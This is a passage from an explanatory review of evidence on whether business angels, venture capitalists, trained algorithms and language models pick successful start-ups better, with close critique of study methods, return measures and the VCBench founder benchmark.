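A company's return was the yearly growth rate of its share price from the purchase to the end of the study. Few of the companies had been sold, so the platform's staff usually estimated the final price. By this measure the angels earned 2.56% a year and the algorithm 7.26%. The difference of 4.7 percentage points is 184% of the angels' return, a figure that is large mainly because the angels earned so little.

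Luleå University of Technology's *AI or human* (2020), a press account of the research, describes the algorithm as picking from all 623 offers. In the comparison of returns, however, it picked from the 51 that angels had already chosen, so its picks relied partly on their judgment. The paper gives no return for portfolios drawn at random from those 51, so it is hard to tell how much of the 7.26% came from the algorithm's predictions and how much from equal stakes in companies that people had selected.

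### The angels who won

Blohm and colleagues measured angels' experience by how many investments they had made through the platform and split the sample at the median. Luleå's account sets the threshold for an "expert" at ten investments. The more experienced angels earned 5.20% a year and the others 0.31%, so experience alone was not enough to beat the algorithm.

The researchers also measured three biases. For local bias, they used the share of an angel's investments in the angel's own country. For overconfidence, they used how far the angel's largest stake exceeded his or her usual stake, in standard deviations. For loss aversion, the tendency to mind losses more than one values equal gains, they used the average maturity of the companies chosen, reasoning that people who fear losses avoid very young firms. The table shows yearly returns for angels above and below the median on each bias.

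| Bias | Experienced, low bias | Experienced, high bias | Less experienced, low bias | Less experienced, high bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local bias | 6.80% | 3.74% | 3.86% | −3.65% |
| Loss aversion | 14.41% | −1.34% | 0.81% | −0.45% |
| Overconfidence | 13.77% | 2.06% | 1.26% | −2.41% |
| All three | 22.75% | 2.87% | 3.51% | −20.52% |

Experienced angels with low loss aversion or low overconfidence earned more than the algorithm's 7.26% return, and those with low local bias roughly matched it. Experienced angels who were low on all three biases earned 22.75%. Less experienced angels earned less than the algorithm, however unbiased they were.

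### How many people were in the winning group?

Blohm and colleagues don't report how many angels were low on all three biases. The sample sizes in their tables, 15,000 for experienced angels and 17,500 for the rest, are counts of simulated draws. These counts are consistent with 2,500 draws for each portfolio size and a cutoff of ten investments for experienced angels. The 255 angels in the sample had made 4.92 investments on average, and none had made fewer than three, so at most about 70 could have made ten or more.

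The published statistics narrow the number much further. The winning group's returns had a lowest value of 11.19%, a highest of 67.06%, a mean of 22.75% and a standard deviation of 22.63 points. When values lie between a known lowest and highest figure, their standard deviation cannot be larger than

√((highest − mean) × (mean − lowest))

Here the maximum is √(44.31 × 11.56), or 22.63, which matches the reported figure. A set of values reaches this maximum only if every value equals either the lowest or the highest, so the winning group contained just two different returns, 11.19% and 67.06%. The group was most likely two people whose portfolios the simulation drew repeatedly, since angels who chose their own companies and stakes would be unlikely to have identical returns.

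The 67% portfolio must have made up about a fifth of the draws to produce the mean. Without that portfolio, the group's lead over the algorithm drops from 15.5 points to 3.9. The paper reports these differences as highly significant (p < 0.001), but the test treats thousands of draws as separate investors, and drawing the same angel a thousand times gives no evidence of whether a third angel would do as well.

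The results for the larger groups in the table are less fragile, but the groups include some of the same angels. The 67.06% portfolio, for example, is also the best among experienced angels with low loss aversion, low overconfidence and low local bias.

### Whether the measures capture bias

All three measures describe an angel's portfolio, which can look biased even when the angel is not. About 58% of the platform's investments were in Switzerland, so a Swiss angel who picked from them at random would score high on local bias, while a German angel who did so would score very low.

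The overconfidence measure depends on how many investments someone has made. With three stakes, the largest can be at most about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, while with ten it can reach 2.8. Blohm and colleagues report that 91% of angels had a stake more than one standard deviation above their average, but most sets of unequal numbers include a number that far above the average. An angel might also have had a good reason to put more money into a company. The loss-aversion measure mostly shows who bought into very young companies, which may have risen more in value during the years studied.

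Experience has a similar problem, because the number of investments used to measure it is also the size of the portfolio. Antretter, Sirén and colleagues studied how spreading money across industries affects returns for 142 members of an angel platform in *Should business angels diversify their investment portfolios to achieve higher performance?* Angels with ten companies can spread their money more widely than angels with three, and the comparison with the algorithm does not separate the effect of diversification from the effect of what the angels learned.

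They also probably did not learn much from these investments. Kahneman and Klein's second condition for trusting intuition is practice with quick, clear feedback, and an angel who made ten investments in four and a half years would have known the final result of very few of them by the tenth. If experienced angels were better, they had probably gained their skill elsewhere, in an earlier career or in deals outside the platform, which the researchers could not count.

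### Access, price and help

In the simulation the algorithm could invest in any of the 51 companies at the price the angels had paid. This is a mild assumption for one user, since another €9,500 would hardly change the terms. But an algorithm investing alone would have no deal leader, the experienced angel who negotiated those terms for the whole group and usually joined the company's board afterwards.

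The algorithm had the benefit of hindsight because its training data included which companies had survived up to June 2018. Nobody could have used it when the first deals closed in 2013. Blohm and colleagues write that the angels and the algorithm had the same information, but the angels could watch founders pitch and question them, and none of the 42 predictors measured that.

*Are Some Angels Better than Others?* (Karlsen, Kisseleva and colleagues, 2024) shows why an angel's deal terms and involvement matter. It uses Norwegian tax records of every share purchase by a private individual in a private company from 2003 to 2018, covering 76,338 angels in 49,718 young firms. Angels with a personal connection to the founder earned much more than other angels in the same company, so picking better companies cannot explain the gap. Angels on the board also earned more, partly because they tended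 to invest earlier, at lower prices. The researchers could not see which companies angels had turned down, so they could not fully separate the effect of choosing good companies from the effect of helping them.

In the European study, the deal leader's help benefited every stake in a deal, including the algorithm's hypothetical one, so it gave neither side an unfair advantage. However, this means the 7.26% is the return of an algorithm investing alongside people, and is little evidence of how one would perform if it replaced them.

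### A few big winners

Angel returns are heavy-tailed, meaning a few extreme successes make up much of the total. In the Norwegian records, more than a third of completed investments lost everything, and only about a quarter returned more than the angel had put in. The average investment returned about twice the amount invested, while the top 1% returned more than fifty times. If each investment counts equally, the top 1% therefore supplied at least a quarter of all the money returned.

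A sample of 51 companies is small for returns like these. If each company had a 1% chance of being such a winner, the sample would have a 60% chance of containing none. Whether one such company happened to be on the platform could therefore change the ranking of the angels and the algorithm.

Blohm and colleagues also averaged returns in a way that makes big winners count for less. Suppose an investor puts €1,000 into each of two companies. After four years one is worth sixteen times as much, a gain of 100% a year, and the other is worthless, a loss of 100% a year. The average of the two rates is zero, but the investor has turned €2,000 into €16,000, a gain of 68% a year. Averaging yearly rates favors avoiding failures, which the algorithm was built to do, and can hide the value of an angel who found the one big success.

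In an earlier test by members of the same research group, the result depended heavily on portfolio size. The angel platform GoBeyond (2019) reported that an algorithm using Twitter data had picked from companies the platform's members had already funded between 2013 and 2017. The algorithm's returns averaged above 40% a year across portfolio sizes but fell steeply as portfolios grew, and the angels did much better than the algorithm with portfolios of seven or more companies. The later paper compares both experienced and less experienced angels with a single average for the algorithm, 7.26%. If the algorithm's returns also fell with portfolio size in that study, a fair comparison for angels with ten or more companies would use a figure below 7.26%.

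GoBeyond's figures also depend on valuation, because about half of the total was an estimate. By the end of 2018, its members had received 21.7 million Swiss francs in cash from nine sales, and the platform valued their stakes in the 79 companies still active at 23.7 million.

### Skill or luck?

Blohm and colleagues found no sign that angels with poor results had stopped investing, which would have left the lucky ones looking experienced. They got similar results when they measured experience by time on the platform, penalised returns for downside risk, averaged returns differently or removed companies whose valuation had never changed. These checks don't add any angels to the group that beat the algorithm. The researchers also let the algorithm choose from random groups of 40 companies that included unfunded ones. It picked companies with positive returns more often than chance would, and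 those with negative returns less often. This is some evidence that it could screen companies without the angels' help, although the researchers had no returns for the unfunded ones.

The Norwegian records are better evidence that some angels have lasting skill. About 40% of the variation in returns was tied to who the investor was. That probably overstates skill, since an investor's average over two or three deals depends heavily on luck. Success carried over only weakly from one investment to the next. An angel whose previous return was 10% higher could expect the next to be about 0.7% higher. Good first results also made angels slightly more likely to invest again, a selection effect that Blohm and colleagues did not find on their platform.

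Angels whose wealth, experience and connections predicted the best returns were barely more likely than middling ones to make moderate gains, but they were 1.2 percentage points more likely to make an investment in the top 5%. Angels who knew the industry, had ties to the founders or took an active role in the company also tended to get better returns. This fits the idea that people do better where they know something a model lacks, and suggests that an algorithm trained to predict survival was predicting the wrong outcome. Blohm and colleagues drew nearly the opposite lesson, that investors may earn more by judging whether a business will survive than by looking for a rare big success.

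Some of the successful angels may have been good at choosing whom to follow. An average of 17 angels joined each deal on the European platform, and experienced angels are better at imitating the right people, according to a summary by the Swedish research institute Esbri of a later paper that Antretter co-wrote. The researchers acknowledged that their comparison with the algorithm did not measure herding.

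In *Algorithms and venture investment decisions*, Levy and Liguori (2021) objected to the assumption that the algorithm was an unbiased benchmark, since algorithms can absorb bias from their data. According to Luleå, Malin Malmström, who worked on a companion article in *Harvard Business Review*, agrees. If women founders received less money in the past and their companies did worse as a result, the algorithm will learn to avoid them.

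Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with other angels or a newer algorithm. In *Predicting Business Angel Early-Stage Decision Making Using AI*, Katcharovski had language models score 600 pitches from the television programme *Shark Tank* on eight factors. A model fitted to those scores predicted with 85% accuracy whether the investors would make a deal, but it did not forecast their returns.

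## Venture capitalists against statistical models and random selection

Venture capitalists invest in young companies for a living, whereas business angels invest their own savings. A venture fund raises money from pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families. Its partners buy shares in young companies, advise them, and try to sell the shares at a profit some years later. Because they work full time and see far more companies than angels do, any advantage of professional judgment in early-stage investing should show in their results.

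### From thousands of pitches to a few big winners

Venture capitalists turn down most of the companies they consider. Lyonnet and Stern (2025), in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, cite a survey in which the average American venture capital firm considered two hundred companies and invested in four.

*Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) followed the process inside one Chicago firm that backs very young companies in the American Midwest. The firm considered 8,815 deals between August 2015 and December 2021, which it found through conferences, start-up events, cold emails, referrals and other investors. It rejected most after a quick look, for reasons that included market, competition, location and price. It analysed 366 in depth, scoring each one on its team, market, product and prospects of raising more money or finding a buyer. It invested in 114,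 or 1.3% of the total.

Partners expect most of these investments to disappoint because venture returns, like angel investors' returns, are heavy-tailed. In the full record of one venture investor, about 8% of investments produced about 55% of gross returns (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf 2014, as reported in Jackson and Strebulaev 2026, *Human Capital in Venture Capital*). The table shows how 89 of the Chicago firm's investments stood in December 2022. The multiple is the value of a stake divided by what the firm paid for it. Each of the last two rows is a subset of the row above it.

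| Venture money the company raised | Companies | Average multiple | Median multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10 million | 63 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| $10 million or more | 26 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| $25 million or more | 13 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| $50 million or more | 5 | 9.7 | 8.2 |

The typical company in the top row was worth about what the firm had paid. The average is higher because one company in that row, which had raised less than $1 million, sold for almost 70 times the investment. Without that sale, the average would be about 1.4 times the investment. If the firm had put the same sum into each of the 89 companies, that sale and the five companies in the bottom row would make up about 45% of the portfolio's value. An investor therefore learns only a little from how many of a model's predictions were right, and much more from whether the model would have kept the company that sold for almost 70 times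 the investment.

### What happened to the companies nobody funded?

A fund's investments have a purchase price and, eventually, a sale price. If a model prefers a company that every fund rejected, there is no return to compare. The company may have closed for lack of money, or it may have become a sound small business that would have made a poor venture investment. Economists call this the selective-labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases have a recorded outcome. The same problem arises in bail decisions, since nobody learns whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have come back for trial.

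Rejected companies might not have done as well as funded ones with the same records, because a partner may have seen something the records leave out. Suppose a partner met the founders of two companies with the same records and turned one down because its founders were already quarrelling. Giving both companies the same expected return assumes that what the partner saw was useless for predicting returns, which is the point in dispute.

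The angel study avoided the problem by predicting survival and comparing returns only among funded companies. The venture studies each avoided it in a different way, and each method has its own weakness.

### Rescoring the deals that got money

Diag Davenport's working paper *Predictably Bad Investments* (2022), written while he was finishing a doctorate at the University of Chicago, is the source of the widely repeated claim that half of venture deals are avoidable mistakes. He studied only companies that had received money. According to Chicago Booth Review's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners* (2022), his sample was the 16,054 companies that had been through one of the top 100 accelerators or incubators (programmes that train and advise new companies) between 2009 and 2016. He collected data from the commercial database PitchBook on their share sales over the following five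 years, worth more than $9 billion. He trained an algorithm on the companies' early finances, their founders' backgrounds and descriptions of their products to predict which ones would go public, be bought or reach a large later funding round. According to LeCompte, in *Machines Smarter than Expert Investors?*, Davenport trained the algorithm on 2009–2013 and tested it on 2014–2016.

Davenport called an investment predictably bad if its predicted return, based on what was known at the time, was below that of an easily available alternative, such as an index of large American companies. About half of the investments were predictably bad. Putting that money into the alternative would have added about $900 million, or ten cents for every dollar invested, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Are some VC investments predictably bad?* (2022). Institutional Investor's *Venture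 Capitalists Are Making Predictably Bad Investments* reports that only 5% of the companies the algorithm marked as poor reached an exit.

This design avoids the selective-labels problem, because both the funded companies and the index have known returns. But it can show only which deals to drop, not which rejected companies to add. The margin is also smaller than "half of all deals" might suggest. If the bad half of the deals took about half the money, each dollar invested in them returned about 20 cents less than the alternative. An early 10% stake in one company that grew to be worth $10 billion would more than cover the whole $900 million. Companies of that size dominate the data. In passages from the paper that a reader posted on societas.online, Davenport writes that two accelerators account for over 70% of the market value of all the companies, and that one of the two had backed only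 three companies, including Uber. The split into good and bad halves could therefore have looked very different if one very large company had been in the other half.

Jang and Kaplan also call the study incomplete because PitchBook shows what is known about a company now, which may differ from what investors could see when they decided. Davenport's founder data included how many board seats a founder held, for example. Successful founders get invited onto boards, so a record updated after the success would let the algorithm predict success partly from its consequences. Testing on later years would not expose the problem, because the later records would contain the same hindsight.

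### Following every new company in France

Lyonnet and Stern had outcomes for companies that no venture fund had backed. Every four years the French statistical office surveys a representative sample of people who have just started a business. Lyonnet and Stern combined four of these surveys, from 1998 to 2010, with tax records that show revenue for nearly every French company. That gave them 121,936 new companies. They trained an algorithm on the 84,583 companies from the first three surveys and tested it on the 37,353 from 2010, of which 120, about 0.3%, had received venture capital.

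The algorithm predicted each company's revenue five years after founding, using more than a hundred facts that an investor could learn at a first look, including the founder's age, education, experience and plans to hire. Lyonnet and Stern compared the 120 companies with the highest predictions with the 120 that venture funds had chosen. On a logarithmic scale, with closed companies counted as zero, average revenue was 2.43 for all new companies, 2.82 for the venture-backed ones and 6.05 for the algorithm's picks. Fewer of the algorithm's picks had closed, and more of them had done very well.

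A logarithmic scale counts growth from €100,000 to €1 million as much as growth from €1 million to €10 million, and it penalises closure heavily. Both features favour a steady business over a gamble on an enormous one, but venture funds make their money from such gambles. The venture-backed companies that were still trading averaged 4.07 on this scale, or roughly €60,000 a year if the unit is thousands of euros, as the other figures imply. Some of them may have been failing slowly, but others may still have been developing a product. Lyonnet and Stern defend revenue as a measure by showing that companies in the top 1% by revenue when investors sold them were, on average, in the top tenth by price. But this evidence covers revenue at the time of sale, and a biotechnology company may have no revenue at the age of five.

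They also trained versions of the algorithm on other outcomes, including estimated valuations and reaching the top 5% by revenue, and its picks beat the venture-backed companies on those too. The exception was exits (sales and listings), where the version trained to predict them found exactly as many as the venture capitalists had. This measure favours venture capitalists because they work hard to bring exits about.

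Lyonnet and Stern estimated returns by multiplying each company's revenue by a typical price-to-revenue ratio for its industry and applying typical French deal terms. Dropping the half of the venture-backed companies with the lowest predictions would have raised the average return multiple by 40%. Choosing only from the top 1% of all predictions would have raised it by nearly 200%, and choosing the companies with the highest predictions in the industries and places where funds had invested would have raised it by 50%. A 40% gain means that the discarded half held about 30% of the portfolio's estimated value, so the algorithm's ranking of these companies was useful but far from precise.

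Jang and Kaplan object that the French data do not show which companies venture funds considered. Many founders never look for venture capital, and a profitable building firm has little reason to. Lyonnet and Stern responded by limiting the algorithm to founders whose survey answers about money trouble, growth, innovation and hiring resembled those of venture-backed founders. The gap narrowed but did not close. The founders in this group that the algorithm rated highest named raising outside money as their main obstacle, which suggests that some would have welcomed an investor. However, more than half had taken out a bank loan in the company's name, and banks look for borrowers who will repay rather than companies with a one-in-fifty chance of huge success.

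The comparison also puts the algorithm at a disadvantage in two ways. Most of its picks had no venture capitalist to advise them or make introductions, while the funds' companies did. The funds could also have met the founders, while the algorithm had only a questionnaire. The algorithm's picks would have been the poorer investment only if the venture capitalists had accepted terms in the worst 8% of French deals. When Lyonnet and Stern looked only at venture-backed companies, whose founders clearly wanted the money, the algorithm still distinguished weaker companies from stronger ones in advance.

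### Ten profiles, and a rival who picks at random

A direct contest avoids the selective-labels problem if the organiser already knows how every company turned out. Retterath, in *Human Versus Computer*, trained an algorithm on data about 77,279 young European companies to predict success or failure over the next three to five years. In an online survey, 111 investment professionals received one-page profiles of ten companies and chose the five most promising. Given the same information, the algorithm beat the median investor by 25% and the average investor by 29%.

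With only five picks, if the score depends on the number of correct ones, the algorithm could beat the median investor by 25% only by getting five right against four. The average investor would then have had about 3.9 right. The algorithm's lead is therefore about one company, from a single set of ten companies. The survey measured the investors fairly well, because there were 111 of them, but it tested the algorithm only once. An algorithm with an 87% chance of being right on each pick would get all five right in about half of such tests.

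The result still fits what psychologists have found since Meehl, that a rule tends to predict at least as well as a person who has the same information. Retterath recommended that funds use an algorithm to narrow the field and have their staff spend their time on the remaining companies, where they can meet founders and compete for the deal.

Bissoto (2024), in *Venture Selection Via Machine Learning*, reports even larger gains, but no professionals took part. The data were 34,902 American funding rounds from the database Crunchbase, starting in 1995. About 7% involved a company that later listed on a stock exchange, which Bissoto counted as success. Models trained only on information available at the time predicted which rounds would succeed. Bissoto compared them with an imaginary "average investor" who knows only the success rate at each stage and picks that share of companies at random.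 The best-known of the algorithms put 55% more money into successes and 52% less into failures than this investor did.

A real fund might also beat random picking, which is a low bar. But in the early Series A and Series B rounds, where data are scarcest, the algorithms' precision was nearly four times that of random choice. At a success rate of 7%, that means roughly one pick in four went public. An ordinary regression did no better than chance there. One of Bissoto's results is somewhat suspect, however. An algorithm that used only features of a company's name raised precision at Series D from 18% to 26%. Names may carry real information about a business or its founders, but Crunchbase may also list some companies under names they took later, when they were already doing well. That would be the same kind of hindsight that Jang and Kaplan suspect in PitchBook.

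If investors adopt such tools, they will bid for the same companies, and any easy gains should shrink. To test this, Bissoto retrained the algorithms on moving windows of recent years. Success at Series A became slightly harder to predict from around 2015–2016. Google and Meta released free machine-learning software at about that time, and the share of funding rounds for future listed companies in which Alphabet, Meta or Microsoft took part rose from 1.2% before 2016 to about 6.25% afterwards. The timing is consistent with investors adopting the tools, but the decline is small and comes near the end of the sample, when a company that raised its Series A in 2016 may not have had time to list.

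*Data-driven Investors* (Bonelli, 2023) found that venture firms that adopted data tools shifted towards companies resembling ones that investors had already backed. Within that group they avoided more failures, but they became less likely to pick a rare major success. That may be a bad trade. Suppose 7% of investments succeed and the rest return nothing. For a total gain of 25%, each success must pay back about 18 times its cost. If a tool raises the success rate to 8%, each success needs to pay back only about 16 times its cost. The tool therefore improves returns only if it reduces the average payoff from a success by less than an eighth. Bissoto blames the way investors use the tools, since the algorithms in that study could avoid failures without giving up the largest successes.

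### Founders or the business?

Investors distinguish between a startup's founders (the "jockey") and its business (the "horse"). In all three datasets where researchers examined how investors weigh the two, they concluded that investors give founders too much weight. Davenport compared the words that best described good and bad investments, and found that good investments were associated with details about the product and bad ones with details about the founders.

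Lyonnet and Stern measured the tendency trait by trait. They first predicted each company's chance of an exit from everything in the survey, then checked whether a single trait, such as the founder's sex, still helped to predict who got venture money after accounting for that chance. It would not if investors gave the trait its proper weight. Relative to the ordinary funding rate, men were 1.4 times as likely to get funding as the effect of being male on exits justified. The figure was two for founders based in Paris and three for graduates of the elite *grandes écoles*.

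Their explanation is what the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called representativeness, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a type. The type is partly accurate. Suppose elite graduates make up 6% of founders, as in the French survey, and 20% of top performers. If 1% of all founders become top performers, an elite graduate's chance of becoming one is still only 3.3%. Investors who remember how many winners were elite graduates will tend to put it much higher.

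Some of the excess could reflect sound judgment. If elite graduates also tended to propose more ambitious companies, and the survey did not capture ambition, investors who responded to the ambition would appear to be responding to the degree. Jang and Kaplan's evidence helps because they had the Chicago firm's own marks, given before anyone knew the outcome. Companies with a high team mark were more likely to raise at least $1 million, but only the marks for market and product helped predict which companies would raise more than $10 million, survive or fail. Jang and Kaplan suggest that founders matter most while they are working out what to sell, and that later the business can outgrow them.

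A simpler explanation for the team result may be that the team mark predicts what other investors like, since they decide whether a company raises its first million. That would explain why the mark loses its predictive power later, when customers have more say. Still, in an earlier version of the paper, Jang and Kaplan found that companies with high marks for both market and team were particularly likely to succeed, as were those with high marks for both market and product.

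### Would random picks do as well?

Investors who overrate founders could still be good at choosing companies overall, as the Chicago firm seems to have been. About 10% of all the companies it considered went on to raise at least $10 million in venture money, compared with 15% of those it analysed in depth and turned down and 32% of those it funded. With 114 companies in one of the last two groups and about 250 in the other, a gap that wide between them would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. The firm rarely led deals or sat on boards, so its help is unlikely to explain much of the difference, although it expected to help its companies raise further money. The 10% figure is a weaker comparison, because the firm rejected some of those companies only for being in the wrong place or at the wrong stage.

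Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf studied a successful venture capital firm whose partners had scored each deal when they invested. Jang and Kaplan report that the scores bore no relation to how the deals turned out. The partners may still have had good judgment, because they scored only companies they had already decided to back, and those companies were probably much alike in the qualities the partners valued. Suppose a score correlates at 0.30 with success across all applicants, and the firm funds the top 1% by that score. If scores and success are both normally distributed, the correlation among the funded companies drops to about 0.10, and detecting it reliably would take nearly 800 investments. A firm can therefore be good at rejecting weak companies even if its scores don't appear to predict which of its investments will succeed.

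*Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) compares investors across the industry with chance, using Crunchbase data on 8,249 investors and 26,522 companies founded between 2010 and 2022. For each investor, the researchers built 1,000 portfolios by replacing every real deal with a random one from the same year, industry group and region. A fund with three European health deals in 2016 would get three random European health deals from that year. Crunchbase rarely has share prices, so the researchers scored each deal by dividing the size of the company's next funding round by the size of the current one. A deal scored zero if the company raised nothing more within three years.

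The real portfolios looked almost exactly like the random ones. The share with no company that raised again was about two percentage points lower for the real portfolios. Portfolios with an average score of five or more were no more common than chance would produce. Among thousands of people choosing at random, a few will do very well by luck. To test whether the best investors did better than that, Knicker and colleagues compared the top investor with the expected top score among the same number of random choosers, the second with the second, and so on. Even the best investors did not beat the score that chance predicted for their rank.

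The random portfolios, however, consisted entirely of companies that some venture investor had chosen to fund, and by construction they have the same average as the real ones. The test therefore compares venture capitalists with one another and cannot show whether the industry as a whole chooses better than someone picking at random from the applicants. Jang and Kaplan's comparison of funded with rejected companies bears on that question, but only for one firm. Both results can be true if investors are fairly good at turning down hopeless companies but differ little from one another in choosing among the rest.

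The test could also miss a skilled minority. Suppose 8,000 investors each have a 3% chance of a very high score, so that about 240 get one. If one investor in twenty had double the chance, the expected number would be 252. Luck alone moves the count by about 15 up or down, so the extra 12 would go unnoticed. The scores also miss the largest payoffs. The company that earned the Chicago firm almost 70 times its money had raised less than $1 million, and it would have scored zero unless it had raised a new round within three years. Knicker and colleagues warn against concluding that individual investors lack skill, and note that their benchmark ignores differences in access and reputation.

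### Lasting success: choosing better, or getting in?

If results were pure luck, an investor's record would not predict the outcome of the next deal. Knicker and colleagues did not test this, but Jackson and Strebulaev did, using archived websites of American venture firms from 1996 to 2025 to trace the careers of some 100,000 people, about 37,000 of whom were investment professionals. Success was extremely concentrated. Only 38% of those with any investments ever had a successful one, and about 5% of investors made roughly 90% of the $1.2 trillion in net profits. Heavy-tailed returns would produce a good deal of concentration even if nobody had any skill, so repeated success is better evidence of skill. Someone with one earlier success was about two percentage points more likely to succeed with the next investment, and someone with five was about seven points more likely. Seven points is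 a 47% increase over the average success rate, which was therefore roughly 15%.

Jackson and Strebulaev cite similar results. Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf (2015) found that the individual investor on a company's board mattered more than the investor's firm, and accounted for 12% of the variation in whether companies went public. Harris and colleagues (2023) found that firms with a fund in the top quarter by returns tended to stay there, beating the bottom quarter by more than 30 percentage points a year.

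An investor's lasting success has at least three possible sources. The investor may choose companies better, help them more, or see deals that others don't. Founders with several offers often take the famous investor's money, partly because the name attracts staff, customers and more investors. One lucky early success could therefore bring an investor better companies and more success without any improvement in judgment. Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2020) traced lasting success back to early successes of this kind.

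Jackson and Strebulaev used Forbes magazine's Midas List, an annual ranking of 100 venture capitalists, to test access separately. They reconstructed how Forbes draws up the list and compared investors who only just made it with those who only just missed, two groups that should have been about equally good. Over the next few years, those on the list were 4% to 8% more likely to have backed a successful company, or about 0.13 extra successes each. The gain came from new investments, while the companies these investors already owned did no better than before. Appearing in a magazine does not improve an investor's judgment, so better access is the most likely cause. The gain came mostly from companies that later went public or reported high valuations, not from companies with high exit multiples. Being on the list may have helped investors get into sought-after companies, but at prices that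 already reflected the demand.

The experiment covers people who were already near the top, and 0.13 of a success is small compared with the careers of the 5% who made most of the profits. It shows that access matters, but not that access explains all of investors' success. The Chicago firm began with a fund of $1 million, made small investments and had no famous name to attract founders, yet the companies it funded did better than those it rejected after examining them just as closely. This suggests the firm had some skill at selection, at least in separating plausible companies from the rest.

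The value of a model's advantage also depends on access to deals. Lyonnet and Stern's algorithm could add any company in France to its portfolio without the founder's consent, but a fund that used it would still have to win the deal. Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues (2026) interviewed people in the venture capital industry who were introducing AI. It sped up their search for companies and their background checks, while people kept the final decision. The researchers concluded that AI struggles to reproduce conviction and gut feeling and cannot easily replace investors' networks. Interviews with people who choose companies for a living are weak evidence that gut feeling picks winners, but the Midas List experiment supports the claim about networks.

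## Language models judging start-up founders

The algorithms that competed with venture capitalists all learned from thousands of companies with known outcomes. A language model can judge a founder from a written profile without that training, by drawing on its general knowledge. If that knowledge can replace past cases, language models should be useful where there are too few successes to fit a rule to. Chen and colleagues built VCBench to test this, and compared nine language models with the track records of professional investors.

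The benchmark contains profiles of 9,000 founders, most of whom started American companies between 2010 and 2018. Of these, 810 (9%) met the benchmark's $500 million standard for success. Each profile gives the founder's industry, degrees, previous jobs and any earlier companies they sold or took public. Chen and colleagues left out anything that happened after the company's founding and gave the models no information about the product, the customers or the other founders.

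### Hiding the founders' identities

A language model's training text may include news about these founders. If the model can identify the founder from a profile, it can give the right answer without judging the career. In an early trial, Chen and colleagues gave a profile without a name to o3, an OpenAI model that works through a problem in steps before answering. The profile mentioned a senior job at a consumer genetics company worth more than $3 billion and an earlier one at a start-up that had sold for more than $150 million. The model searched the web and named the founder in under two minutes.

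The researchers then removed all names, places and dates. They replaced each university with its position in a world ranking, and job dates with durations such as two to three years. They also grouped the values of earlier exits into bands, merged 314 industry labels into 61, and dropped any founder whom a model had identified at least twice.

To test the anonymisation, they asked two models to identify 300 successful founders, who are the hardest to disguise. DeepSeek-R1, which had no web access, identified 17.2% of them before anonymisation and 1.3% afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web, identified 77.0% before and 15.1% afterwards. Small trials suggested that unsuccessful founders were about a third as likely to be identified, so recognising a founder is a hint that the founder succeeded.

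Anonymisation also lowered the models' scores. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, saw the original records, 45.8% of the founders it picked had succeeded, compared with 29.1% when it saw the anonymised profiles. Some of the drop may come from losing useful detail, but Chen and colleagues suspect that most of it occurs because the models can no longer recognise people.

The remaining chance of recognising founders probably has little effect on GPT-4o's result. At a recognition rate of 1.3%, a model would recognise about ten of the 810 successful founders, and GPT-4o correctly picked 131. But GPT-5 correctly picked only 35 and DeepSeek-V3 only 24, so ten recognised founders could explain a large part of their results. In a separate check, o3 named 4.3% of 300 founders. The researchers read the models' written reasoning and found no case in which a model named a founder while making a prediction.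 This is reassuring, but the written reasoning may leave out things that influenced the answer.

### Why GPT-5 scored below GPT-4o

Chen and colleagues ranked the models by F0.5. Like the F1 score in the Dutch birth competition, it combines precision (the share of picks that succeeded) with recall (the share of all successes that the model picked):

F0.5 = (1.25 × precision × recall) / (0.25 × precision + recall)

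F0.5 gives precision more weight than recall, on the assumption that a bad investment costs a fund more than a missed one. This assumption is debatable because a few huge successes supply most of the profit in this business. The table gives each model's average over six equal parts of the data.

| Model | Founders picked per 1,000 | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 29.1% | 16.2% | 25.1% |
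| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 | 37.6% | 8.4% | 22.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31 | 29.5% | 10.1% | 21.2% |
| o3 | 15 | 42.4% | 7.0% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 309 | 17.2% | 59.0% | 20.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 259 | 16.9% | 48.6% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 494 | 12.6% | 69.1% | 15.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 11.8% |

GPT-5 came out more than a year after GPT-4o but scored far lower because it picked only 64 of the 9,000 founders. More than half of those 64 succeeded, but F0.5 penalises a model heavily for missing the other successful founders. Picking every founder would give a precision of 9% and a recall of 100%, for an F0.5 of 11.0%. DeepSeek-V3, the most precise model in the test, scored barely higher.

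F0.5 therefore depends on both how well a model tells founders apart and how many it picks. A researcher can adjust a fitted model's cutoff to maximize F0.5, but the language models answered yes or no, each with its own cutoff for how promising a founder had to be. Their ranking by F0.5 therefore does not show that GPT-5 was a worse judge of founders than GPT-4o.

### Correcting for the base rate

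Chen and colleagues set the share of successes in VCBench at 9%, instead of the real-life rate of 1.9%, to make the test more reliable. By their figures, 3.2% of the companies backed by Y Combinator, a well-known programme for start-ups, reach the $500 million standard, as do 5.6% of those backed by leading venture firms. GPT-4o's 29.1% is not comparable with these rates, because random picks succeed 9% of the time in VCBench.

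Precision depends on the base rate b in a simple way:

precision = (recall × b) / (recall × b + false-positive rate × (1 − b))

The false-positive rate is the share of failures that the model wrongly picks. Of 1,000 founders in VCBench, 90 succeed and 910 fail. GPT-4o picks about 15 of the successes and 35 of the failures, so its false-positive rate is 3.9%. Of 1,000 founders in real life, 19 succeed and 981 fail. With the same recall and false-positive rate, GPT-4o would pick three successes and 38 failures, a precision of about 7.4%.

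Chen and colleagues instead scaled up the investors' figures in proportion to the base rate, which puts the leading firms at about 26.5%, close behind GPT-4o. This overstates the firms' precision, because precision does not rise in proportion to the base rate. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) lists the leading firms at 23% and Y Combinator at 14%, close to what the formula gives.

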